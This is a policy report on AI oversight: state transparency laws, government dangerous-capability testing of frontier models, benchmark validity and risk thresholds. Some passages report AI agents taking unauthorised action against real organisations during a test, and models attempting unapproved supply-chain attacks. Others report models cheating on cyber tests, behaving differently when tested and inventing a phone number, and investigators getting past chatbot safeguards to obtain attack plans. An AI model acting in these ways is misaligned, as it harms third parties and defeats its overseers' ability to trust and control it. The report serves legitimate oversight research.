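California may act first. An advisory report that Governor Gavin Newsom released on 18 November 2026 recommends transparency into automated AI research, wider incident reporting and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations are not yet law.

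### Beyond the required report

Voluntary agreements are the quickest way to start getting information from developers, and they can cover information that no law yet does. Almost everything publicly known about AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI comes from voluntary reports. But the company decides what to measure and when to stop. Pistillo and colleagues describe METR's November 2026 assessment of AI-driven research at Anthropic as the most extensive independent one so far. Even in that assessment, redactions hid most of the decisive evidence from readers, and a planned check on how much computing power went to safety was dropped midway. Voluntary access for governments, such as the 30-day period in the US scheme, also depends on companies' willingness to share. A company has most reason to withdraw access when the news is bad or when a competitor shares less.

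Inspection powers let officials gather information themselves. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model directly, including through its source code, and fine a developer that refuses. Neither state law gives its office a comparable power. An inspecting office needs staff who understand the answers they get, and it can still miss what it does not know to ask about. A developer could also respond by keeping a model out of the European market. The Commission would then know less about the model, but attackers could still use it in a cyber attack that harms Europeans.

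Whistleblowers can reveal what a company is hiding, especially a gap between its promises and its practice. Ordinary whistleblower protections are poorly suited to AI. In an open letter, current and former employees of AI companies argued that these protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. SB 53 partly addresses this by protecting staff who warn of a serious danger to the public, whether or not the company has broken a rule. But it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer elsewhere who discovers a problem may have to rely on general employment law. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

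CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, wants the US government to set up a secure line for reporting companies that break their commitments or threaten national security. It also proposes legally protecting whistleblowers from retaliation and perhaps paying them, since their careers are likely to suffer. Companies could resist by sharing sensitive information with fewer people. Automation also makes whistleblowing less effective, because nobody can report what an AI agent did if no person read the transcript.

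Outside researchers can find problems that a company's own staff have missed, but they see only released products unless the company invites them in. They also risk losing their accounts or facing legal action if their tests break the company's terms of use. CSET proposes a legal safe harbour that would protect researchers doing valuable tests from both risks. It would mainly help with testing released models, since researchers would still need an invitation to test internal ones.

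These channels work better together than separately. A required report gives officials the company's account, and a whistleblower, researcher or inspector can show that the account is false. Without the report, officials would have no company statement to compare with other evidence.

### Information from governments to companies

CSET argues that governments must also share information with developers. Its first example is security. American companies are building models that CSET believes the Chinese government could currently steal, and intelligence agencies know more than the companies do about how such a theft might happen. Sharing some of that intelligence would expose secret sources, but agencies could still pass on warnings about active threats and lessons from protecting their own facilities. Companies would in turn report the attacks they see on their systems, as firms in other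 industries already do. CSET suggests several channels for this exchange, including a dedicated information-sharing centre for AI companies and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association.

The second example is classified knowledge about chemical and biological weapons. CSET wants CAISI and the US national laboratories to continue testing models against classified data. This lets government specialists use the secrets without sharing them with the company, which only needs to learn how dangerous the model is. The National Nuclear Security Administration already evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks.

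Sharing useful intelligence with companies would also give them a reason to keep talking to officials, which a small fine does not. CSET describes its measures as low in cost and risk. That seems fair for advice on good security practice, but less so for classified testing, which needs cleared staff and secure computers. Shared intelligence would not be enough to protect model weights, and CSET expects that defending even some of them against a hostile state could take years.

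### What the public should learn

Once a government has the information, it must decide how much to publish. CSET would make a good deal public by default:

- the document a developer uses in training to define how its model should behave;
- enough evidence about risk management for outside experts to form their own opinions;
- who has access to advanced abilities such as hacking and military strategy, which could help a few people gain power.

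CSET makes a partial exception for the most advanced capabilities. A government might stay deliberately vague about what a new model can do, at least while it works out a response. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, for instance, attackers learn from an early announcement what to try before anyone has fixed them. But CSET also sees strong reasons to publish even here, because people outside government cannot prepare for a capability they have not heard of, and other countries may assume the worst about a secret programme.

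The two aims conflict less if secrecy has an end date. Officials could receive the information at once and publish it after a fixed period, unless a senior official gives reasons for waiting longer. CSET says "temporarily" but sets no limit, and an agency has little incentive to release a secret it has kept without embarrassment. New York's act sets no end date either. Incident reports stay confidential. From January 2028 the office must summarise them in an annual report, in anonymous and combined form, but it has to send that report only to the governor and senior legislators. The report would help legislators write the next law more than it would help a hospital prepare.

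### Cost and leaks

Developers and some politicians object that reporting is burdensome. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, shared part of this concern even as she signed the first RAISE Act. She wrote in an accompanying memo that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments brought the act close to California's law.

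The present laws apply to few companies. Both states' rules cover only developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and only those above the revenue threshold must submit quarterly summaries. New York lets companies put the required disclosures in documents they already publish with new models. Its office may also accept federal incident reports instead of its own if the federal rules are at least as strict. However, large developers must pay the office's running costs, and a company working in all three places faces three incident reporting deadlines. The objection that reporting is burdensome is therefore stronger against duplicate systems than against reporting itself, and a shared form would address much of it.

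Leaks are a more serious worry, because an office that receives confidential reports from every leading developer is an attractive target for spies. California collects its reports through a confidential portal, and SB 53 exempts them from public-records requests, according to the copy hosted by the law firm Sidley. New York has a similar exemption and must limit internal-use reports to authorised staff. These rules keep journalists and competitors from getting the files through records requests, but they don't stop hackers. Sending summaries instead of full technical details limits the damage from a breach but gives officials less information.

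With published documents, the opposite risk is that companies hide too much. New York allows them to remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each removal as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. A later investigation could examine that text, but the requirement does not give the office a routine right to read it, so for most reports only the company will judge whether its removals were justified.

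## Testing models for dangerous capabilities

A government that relies on developers' reports has to trust the companies' tests, so some governments now run their own. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has tested advanced models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It has tested some before release, sometimes jointly with its US counterpart. Its published work on hacking is detailed enough for a reader to follow a test from start to finish.

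### From a threat to a score

Testers begin with a threat model, which sets out who might cause harm, what the AI model would contribute and who would suffer. The threat model shapes the rest of the test. For example, testers need human volunteers if they are worried about a novice asking for advice, but they need a network for the AI to attack if they are worried about an agent carrying out an attack alone.

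Next they assemble tasks. UK AISI has 96 short hacking tasks, each covering a skill such as finding a weakness in a program. It uses 70 of them to compare models over time. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* divides these 70 by difficulty. Eighteen suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit apprentices, 19 suit practitioners, and eight require an expert with at least ten years in the field.

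Testers then try to draw out the model's abilities, a step called elicitation. They connect the model to software that lets it run commands, see the results and try again. They also try to remove anything that would hide what it can do. In a joint test in July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3, a Chinese model, with American models whose outer safeguards were switched off.

Testers must also decide how much computing a model may use on each attempt. They measure this in tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes. UK AISI normally allows 2.5 million tokens for a short task and up to 100 million for a long simulated attack.

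A model's score is easier to interpret when it can be compared with human performance. UK AISI timed human experts on over a third of its short tasks and used expert estimates for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It can then calculate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a given reliability. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

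An evaluation report has to state the test conditions along with the score. The 16-minute figure holds only for tasks like those in the set, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that time horizons under these conditions had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its estimate three months earlier was eight months. The length of task that models can complete grows almost sixfold in a year at the faster rate and less than threefold at the slower one. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, exceeded both trends.

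### The 32-step network

Short tasks leave out much of what makes a real cyberattack difficult. An attacker has to link dozens of steps across many machines, and getting stuck on one step can end the attempt. UK AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model being tested starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. The institute estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

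*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects results for six models. The table shows four of these, plus an earlier result for Mythos Preview and the result for Kimi K3. Its last column gives the range of true success rates consistent with each count at 95% confidence.

| Model | Token limit per run | Average steps (of 32) | Runs completed | Plausible success rate |
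|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 100 million | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 100 million | – | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 100 million | 17 | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% |

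Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. GPT-5.5 followed within weeks. UK AISI first reported two completions for GPT-5.5 and later three. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) took the short gap between the models as a sign that defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected.

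The newer version of Mythos Preview had six completions, up from three for the earlier version. The two ranges in the last column overlap so much that this difference alone could be due to luck. But the newer version also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulation of an industrial site, in three of ten attempts, and the earlier version had never finished it, so the improvement was probably real. A government that tests only once, before release, could miss such an improvement.

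The earlier failure on Cooling Tower also shows how a low score can mislead. The model got stuck in the office computers before it reached the industrial equipment, so the test didn't show whether it could attack that equipment.

Raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, according to Anterola and colleagues. The relationship is roughly log-linear, so each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same amount, and the researchers saw no sign of it levelling off. GPT-4o had only a tenth of the later models' token budget, so its score of zero is not strictly comparable with theirs. Since it averaged fewer than two steps, more tokens would probably not have changed that score. A larger budget might have made more difference to Opus 4.6, which got halfway.

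Ten runs is also a small sample. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 35% chance of failing all ten runs, and that chance falls to 4% with thirty runs. The computing for thirty runs is affordable. UK AISI put the price of a full-length run at about $85 for Opus 4.6, so thirty would cost around $2,550. Staff time and early access to the model are presumably scarcer than computing.

The best models have improved since April. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the top two completion counts were six and seven out of ten. Four models with private weights had finished the network by then. Kimi K3 lagged well behind, but its developer, Moonshot AI, planned to let anyone download it. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests.

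The network is easier to attack than many real ones. It has no defenders or defensive software, a model is not penalised for setting off alarms, and the designers made sure that the attack can be completed. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once somebody had given it access. The result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-run bank, but it is still serious because many small organisations have weak defences.

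Testing also carries risks. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* disclosed that AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test in 2026. The institute later examined why Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, had pursued an unapproved attack through the software supply chain. It has since changed the security of its test environment and says work remains. Governments that want more realistic tests will need facilities that can contain the models they test.

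### Measuring help to a person

A simulated network shows what a model can do alone. With biological weapons, the usual worry is a person who could not do the work without help, so testers have to measure the person. The standard design is an uplift study, which works much like a drug trial:

1. Researchers recruit people without specialist training and divide them at random into two groups.
2. One group may use the model and the internet, while the other may use only the internet.
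3. Both groups attempt the same tasks, which call for similar skills to making a weapon but involve nothing dangerous.
4. Experts grade the work without knowing who had the model.
5. Researchers compare the two success rates.

Suppose that 15 of 100 people succeed with the model and 10 of 100 succeed without it. The measured uplift is five percentage points, and the success rate with the model is one and a half times the baseline. The 95% confidence interval for the uplift runs from about minus 4 to plus 14 points, so researchers cannot rule out that the model made no difference. They would need nearly 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size.

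A small study that finds no significant uplift is weak evidence of safety. A large study takes time, and developers may release a better model before it ends. Researchers who substitute harmless tasks must also guess how well skill at those tasks predicts skill at the dangerous ones.

This helps explain why expected harm is harder to estimate for biology than for hacking. Anterola and colleagues tried to estimate it for both fields with the same method. They describe their rough figures for cyber attacks as illustrative, and they found the public evidence on biology too limited to support a figure.

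Evaluators can study some questions about biological capabilities without volunteers. In October 2026, UK AISI tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If agents can do this, developers achieve less by restricting access to those tools.

Governments can also test the products people use, with their safeguards on. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok this way in spring 2026 and published the results in November in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026). Investigators randomly assigned two platforms to a bombing scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid.

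Safeguards on all four platforms reacted, for instance by refusing a request or suspending an account. The investigators got past them each time with common methods and obtained a feasible plan from every platform in under 12 hours. They checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), the investigators ran the test once on each platform and did not disclose which platform produced which result.

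This is good evidence that a persistent person could defeat the safeguards on all four products. It does not show how often people would succeed, because there was only one run per platform. The uplift is also uncertain. GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but is concerned that the platforms assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. Measuring the time saved would require a comparison group working without AI. The companies told GAO that they had improved their safeguards since the spring, so the results may not describe their current products.

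### Can tests carry regulatory weight?

If a law imposes costly duties on developers based on a test result, the test needs to be hard for them to dispute. Critics doubt that current tests are good enough. Some of their complaints imply that scores are too high and others that they are too low, so officials cannot simply raise or lower every score to correct them.

Esposito and Zhang's complaint is that tests wear out. In Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, they model how much a test question can reveal about the best systems:

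Value of a question = φ(difficulty − capability) × (1 − exposure)

The function φ is largest when a question is about as hard as the best models can manage, and it shrinks as questions get easier or harder than that. A question that the leading models all answer correctly or all fail cannot distinguish between them. Exposure, which runs from 0 to 1, rises when a question leaks into training data or when developers train their models on similar questions. As models improve, only the hardest questions remain useful, and few experts can write them. Esposito and Zhang expect the cost of replacing questions to rise at an increasing rate.

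UK AISI's own tests are also becoming too easy for the best models. Mythos Preview completed all six of the institute's longest short-form tasks on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, success rates were so high that UK AISI could no longer calculate a time horizon. The 32-step network still distinguishes between models, but it may not for long, because the best ones finish most of their runs.

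Tests can also underestimate a model when they fail to bring out its best performance, a problem called weak elicitation. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, point out that an agent may have the ability being tested but fail because of a broken interface or a check meant to block bots. Thorough elicitation can be expensive. One experiment in which Claude agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code for a computer to run, cost about $20,000, too much to repeat across hundreds of tasks. UK AISI acknowledges that it made no special effort to improve the scores of the downloadable models it compared in July, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

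The institute has also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability tests, which can inflate scores. Models may recognise a test and behave differently than in ordinary use.

Benchmarks can miss important dangers. Caban's *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the capabilities listed under the EU AI Act. About 62% of the relevant coverage concerned a model's tendency to make things up, and 31% concerned reliable performance. No questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, which are central to loss of control.

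That zero applies to the public benchmarks in the analysis, but governments have other tests. UK AISI has built RepliBench to test the abilities a model would need to copy itself, and SandboxEscapeBench to test whether a model can break out of a sealed test environment. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These simulations measure what a model tends to do, which matters as much for loss of control as what it can do. Coverage remains a problem for regulators that depend on public benchmarks and for countries without their own testing body.

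Caban's main argument is that errors multiply. An AI agent's score depends on how well the tasks represent the ability, how closely the simulation resembles reality, and how reliably somebody grades the outcome. If these stages keep 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal, the final score keeps at most

0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42

of it. Some of the errors are embarrassing. In one set of airline booking tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the time. But the formula is a rule of thumb that assumes the errors are independent, and Caban could not measure the grading stage for any of the benchmarks he examined. It also applies less to a simulated network, where testers can check fairly objectively whether the model took control. The simulation's realism remains the weak stage there.

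### Making results good enough to use

Most of these criticisms weaken a reassuring result more than an alarming one. A model that takes over the simulated network without cheating can do so under those conditions, but a model might fail because it lacks the ability, or because of a small budget, poorly designed software or bad luck. A regulator can reasonably require safeguards when a model succeeds without treating a failure as proof that a model is safe.

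Fixed conditions make a success harder to dispute. Anterola and colleagues propose testing every developer's model on the same network, with the same supporting software, 100 million tokens and a number of runs set in advance. They would also require the lower end of the confidence range to be above zero, but this adds little because under their method one completed run always satisfies it, however many runs there are. Fixing the number of runs in advance is important because more runs give a model more chances to finish once.

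A fixed token limit makes models comparable, but it also keeps them from performing at their best, which is the performance a well-funded attacker would try to get. Evaluators should therefore run two versions of a test, one with the standard limit to compare models and one with a much higher limit to look for dangerous capabilities. UK AISI already does something similar by setting tight limits on its short tasks and loose limits on its simulated attacks.

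For grading that involves judgement, Caban proposes a minimum level of agreement between graders. He recommends measuring it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. He would require at least 0.80 for scores that decide whether a company may release a model or has complied with a rule, and at least 0.67 for exploratory work. Agreement is not enough, since graders can all agree about a badly designed task.

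Esposito and Zhang suggest making tests last longer by keeping live questions secret while publishing the procedures for writing and scoring them. They also want public funding for making tests, because private test makers capture only part of the benefit and so invest too little. Secrecy suits state testing bodies fairly well, since they already handle secrets, but it makes unfavourable results harder for developers to check. Independent experts could inspect the questions on everyone's behalf.

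A safety margin can cover some of the remaining error. Karnofsky's buffer, for example, means acting once tests show that a capability is near. Growth rates help to decide how large the margin should be. Suppose a government would consider a model dangerous once it can reliably complete attacks that take an expert eight hours, and that the government needs nine months to prepare. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, they grow almost fourfold in nine months. The government should therefore start preparing when models can reliably complete two-hour tasks, and earlier still if it suspects weak elicitation. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the trend, so a margin based on it would have given less time than planned. A wider margin would help, but it would also cause more false alarms.

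Evaluators use open-ended trials to look for abilities that fixed tests miss. Kapoor and colleagues, who include researchers at UK AISI, favour giving an agent a long, messy real-world task and studying closely what it does. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. In their first trial, they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where some login details were stored. The trial cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on building the app and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had approved it. The agent also invented a phone number for the review process, which a test that recorded only success or failure would have missed.

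Such trials can warn officials early, but they are a poor basis for rules because they are hard to repeat, a few runs cannot rank models, and human help makes it unclear what the agent achieved alone. Dangerous capabilities are also harder to test this way because nobody can let a model attack a real hospital. UK AISI plans to add active defenders and real-time incident response to its simulated networks, and to follow how AI performs in authorised security testing of real systems. These methods would capture much of the realism of a real attack with less of the danger.

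A decision doesn't need to rest on one test if several support the same conclusion. METR's separate work on software tasks implies a doubling time of 4.2 months, close to UK AISI's estimate of 4.7. Kimi K3 fell well behind the leading models both on the simulated network and on 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The most capable models reached the most serious outcome in an average of 20 of those 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 reached it in none.

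Agreement between tests is weaker evidence when the tests share a flaw. Both of Kimi K3's results came from settings where nobody was defending the system, so even together they give little evidence of how the model would perform against a well-defended one. Sceptics raised a similar doubt about Mythos Preview, arguing that Anthropic had exaggerated its abilities, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) responded by compiling all the public evidence. Officials would learn most from adding a different kind of evidence, such as records of real attacks and the defences that stopped them.

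## Setting the threshold

Before a test result can have consequences, a government must decide which results are too dangerous. To do that, it has to choose what to measure and the level at which somebody must act. Laws and proposals use four measures: the computation used in training, what the model can do, the harm it would probably cause, and how fast AI is improving.

| Trigger | What it measures | Earliest warning | How a developer could avoid it | How it goes stale |
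|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Number of operations in training | Before training begins | Build on an existing model, or use more computation when the model runs | Better methods need fewer operations |
| Model capability | Performance on set tasks | During training, once there is a version to test | Run few tests, or make little effort at elicitation | The best models complete every task |
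| Expected harm | Probable damage per year | After capability tests and estimates of attackers and defences | Choose favourable assumptions | Attackers and defenders change |
| Rate of AI progress | Yearly gain in test scores against a past trend | After some months of faster progress | Delay a release | Benchmarks become too easy |

### Training compute

Compute gives the earliest warning because a developer has to plan a large training run and knows roughly how many operations it will take. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, while California and New York use 10^26, as the revoked US order did. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found treaty proposals with thresholds as low as 10^21. This wide range suggests that people choose the numbers by judgement, since nobody has shown how many operations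 make a model dangerous.

One advantage of a compute threshold is that governments can apply it without knowing which danger to look for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends compute thresholds partly on the grounds that capability tests miss failures nobody has foreseen. An unusually large training run is a reason to examine a model closely even if existing tests find nothing wrong.

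A compute threshold becomes outdated quickly. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations today, developers could reach it with 10^25 in about two years at the slowest rate, or about seven months at the fastest. Barnett concludes that thresholds will have to come down.

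There is also pressure to raise the threshold. Leading developers keep training larger models, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models that have become ordinary. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26, partly for this reason. No single threshold can exempt ordinary large models and still cover dangerous small ones.

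Developers can also build a very capable model without crossing the threshold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists four ways: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, or letting the finished model use far more computation on each problem. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 training operations might take only 10^24 if the model makes many attempts or reasons for longer. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce much of a larger one's performance. Counting the computation a model uses after release would only partly help, because users decide how much to use on each problem and the developer cannot know this in advance.

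Officials also have to trust the developer's count, because no jurisdiction has an independent technical way to check it, according to Ansari's study of hardware. Cloud companies' billing records could help now, but they don't cover a developer's own data centres, and a developer could split its training among several providers. Chips that count operations securely would take 18 months to four years to develop, then about four more years to become widespread.

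One alternative is a definition that moves with the technology. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) covers general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also defines frontier AI by its capabilities and sets no compute threshold. A moving definition doesn't become outdated in the same way, but it measures how a model compares with others, not how dangerous it is. A new model that only equalled the best of April 2026 could fall outside the definition by late 2027, even though it could still take over a weakly defended network.

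These weaknesses matter less if crossing the threshold has only minor consequences. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes using compute as a first filter to select models for closer examination and some precautionary security, but not to decide whether a developer may release a model. Such a filter can be set low, because the developer of a harmless model that crosses it only has to do some paperwork and testing.

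### From tolerable harm to a capability threshold

Regulators in older industries often start by deciding how much harm they will tolerate. US aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. For nuclear plants, UK regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable if it is above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable if it is below one in a million. Between those levels, operators must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

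An equivalent rule for AI might limit how much a model may raise the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage. Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in this. The government could hold cyber attacks and biological weapons to the same standard by measuring both in deaths or money. A company that had already accepted a limit would find it harder to decide that whatever risk it found was acceptable. Developers could also look for cheaper safeguards that keep the risk below the limit.

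The main obstacle is that nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and companies and governments each hold only part of the relevant knowledge. Companies also have an incentive to produce low estimates, and the uncertainty makes this easy. Tests of a model's abilities are imperfect too, but they involve much less guesswork.

Koessler and colleagues therefore advise using a risk threshold to help set a capability threshold:

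1. Decide how much harm is tolerable, and how likely it may be.
2. Map the ways in which a model's abilities could lead to that harm.
3. Find the level of ability at which the estimated harm would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back down.

That level of ability becomes the capability threshold, and later decisions rely mainly on testing whether a model has reached it. The estimates should inform the threshold but not determine it, because a regulator may have good reasons to distrust them. This is sensible while the estimates are poor, but it also lets a company ignore an estimate it finds inconvenient. The advice is therefore better suited to a regulator that publishes its reasoning than to a company deciding about its own product.

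Precedents from other industries don't settle how much harm is tolerable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people. The acceptable yearly probability ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Most regulators appear to have copied their limits from others instead of weighing costs against benefits.

A government must also choose the baseline for measuring added risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers use inconsistent baselines. The choice can determine whether a model passes. Suppose the limit is a rise of three percentage points in the chance of an attack, and five successive models each add two points. If officials compare each model with the one before, all five pass, although together they add ten points.

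A fixed baseline prevents this. OpenAI, for example, uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, although each year it gets harder to work out what people could have done with them. Koessler and colleagues also warn against counting models that competitors are expected to release, since every company could then use the others' recklessness to excuse its own.

### An estimate for cyber attacks

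Anterola and colleagues tried to connect harm to capability for cyber attacks. They start with three quantities for each kind of attack:

Expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They subtract the harm that would happen without AI and add up the differences across all kinds of attack. They then scale the total by the release condition, meaning the way in which people get access to the model:

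Added harm = exposure × sum of (harm with AI − harm without AI)

Exposure is 1 when anyone can use the model through a public interface. It is 2 when the weights are downloadable, because users can then copy the model freely and remove its safeguards.

Their baseline is a published estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. For ransomware and similar attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed and cost $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion.

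They then assume that a public model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would lead to 10% more attempts. They put the success rate of these new attempts at 60%, because the model finished UK AISI's simulated network in six of ten runs:

5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion

This counts only the new attempts. If the existing 50,000 also began to succeed 60% of the time, the same kind of attack would add $32 billion. Anterola and colleagues use the simpler method throughout and reach a total of $67.9 billion a year for public access. Other ways of releasing the model give very different totals:

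| Release condition | Estimated added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public interface | $67.9 billion |
| Public interface with stronger safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Access for vetted users only | $0.32 billion |
| Use inside the company only | Under $0.01 billion |

They compare these totals with $1 billion, the amount of damage that counts as catastrophic under California's and New York's laws. To stay below that benchmark, a developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows ($1 billion divided by $67.9 billion).

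A target in this form gives auditors something to check. A company that limits a model to "trusted" users would have to show how often its identity checks admit the wrong person, how often users get around refusals, and how well it protects the weights.

The 1.5% figure deserves little confidence. The authors acknowledge that the inputs other than the worldwide total are their own estimates, and they chose the ten baseline figures to add up to $500 billion. The target varies from about 0.7% to 7% across the full range for the worldwide total. They also calculated the success rate for attacks on large companies by multiplying the chances of completing each stage, which gave 8.4% instead of 60%. Using that rate would reduce the $12 billion in the example to about $1.7 billion.

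The comparison with the law is also inexact, because the legal figure refers to one incident while $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. The estimate ignores the help AI gives defenders, but even if defenders cancelled out all the added harm from phishing, fraud and other simple attacks, about $18 billion would remain. The conclusion that public access exceeds the benchmark is therefore more reliable than any individual figure, although it still depends on the authors' assumptions about how much AI helps attackers.

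A larger problem is that the estimate hardly depends on the capability test, because simple attacks account for most of the harm and their figures don't change with the test result. By the paper's calculation, a model that never finishes the simulated network would still add $49.9 billion a year in harm, fifty times the benchmark. Taken literally, the estimate would justify restricting much weaker models, and it gives no reason to set the threshold at the first completed run.

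Anterola and colleagues accept that their cyber threshold does not depend on the dollar figures. They justify it by noting that no model before 2026 had finished the network. This is a reasonable place to set a first threshold, but Koessler and colleagues recommended using estimates of harm to help set the level, and Anterola and colleagues did not do so.

### Why biology has no number

The same formula fails for biological weapons because nobody can observe any of its three quantities. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that the yearly number is effectively zero, and there is no modern record for calculating a success rate or typical harm. Experts can estimate these quantities, but there are no data to correct their estimates.

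Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the chances of completing each one to estimate the overall chance of success. If an attacker has, say, a 1% chance of getting through the laboratory work, even perfect advice on planning cannot raise the overall chance above 1%. The best models already score near the top on tests of planning knowledge, but there are almost no tests of the later, physical stages. Those stages may also be getting easier as AI design tools and automated laboratories improve, and an attacker who has several ways to complete a stage is harder to stop there.

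Anthropic's trials with human participants come closest to covering the whole process. People using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as people without it. With Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just below the level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Testers judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The trials were small and Anthropic published no confidence intervals, so these differences between models may be due to chance.

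Anterola and colleagues describe a future threshold that would need expert estimates of how much a model helps at each stage, which do not yet exist. A simulation would combine these estimates and their uncertainty. The model would cross the threshold if the simulated uplift at the 90th percentile exceeded a ratio chosen beforehand, such as two, and the help came at the hardest stages.

A government could require safeguards whenever a developer cannot show that its model is below the threshold, rather than wait for definitive evidence that the model has crossed it. OpenAI took this approach when it treated GPT-5 as having reached its "High" level for biology without definitive evidence, and Anthropic took a similar precaution with Opus 4. Some harmless models would then carry safeguards they don't need, but that seems acceptable when the possible harm is so large.

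### Measuring the speed of progress

Anterola and colleagues chose a threshold for automated AI research by comparing those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and looking for a level that all three had in effect accepted. They did not estimate the harm from automated AI research, because it injures nobody directly. The threshold they proposed is a model that makes AI progress at least five times faster than the past trend for at least three months.

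OpenAI's policy describes a fivefold speed-up lasting "several months", and Anthropic's describes a doubling, which they take to last a year. If "several" means three, both amount to one extra year of progress:

(5 − 1) × ¼ year = (2 − 1) × 1 year = 1 year

The measure of progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The rate of progress is the gain in score between two of a company's leading models, divided by the time between them. The trend has to come from a fixed past period, because if it included recent models, it would rise along with them and hide any acceleration.

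Mythos Preview is a test case. Anthropic's models had earlier gained about 16.4 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 161, 16 points more than Opus 4.5 had scored 134 days before. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, or 2.66 times the earlier rate. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross the threshold.

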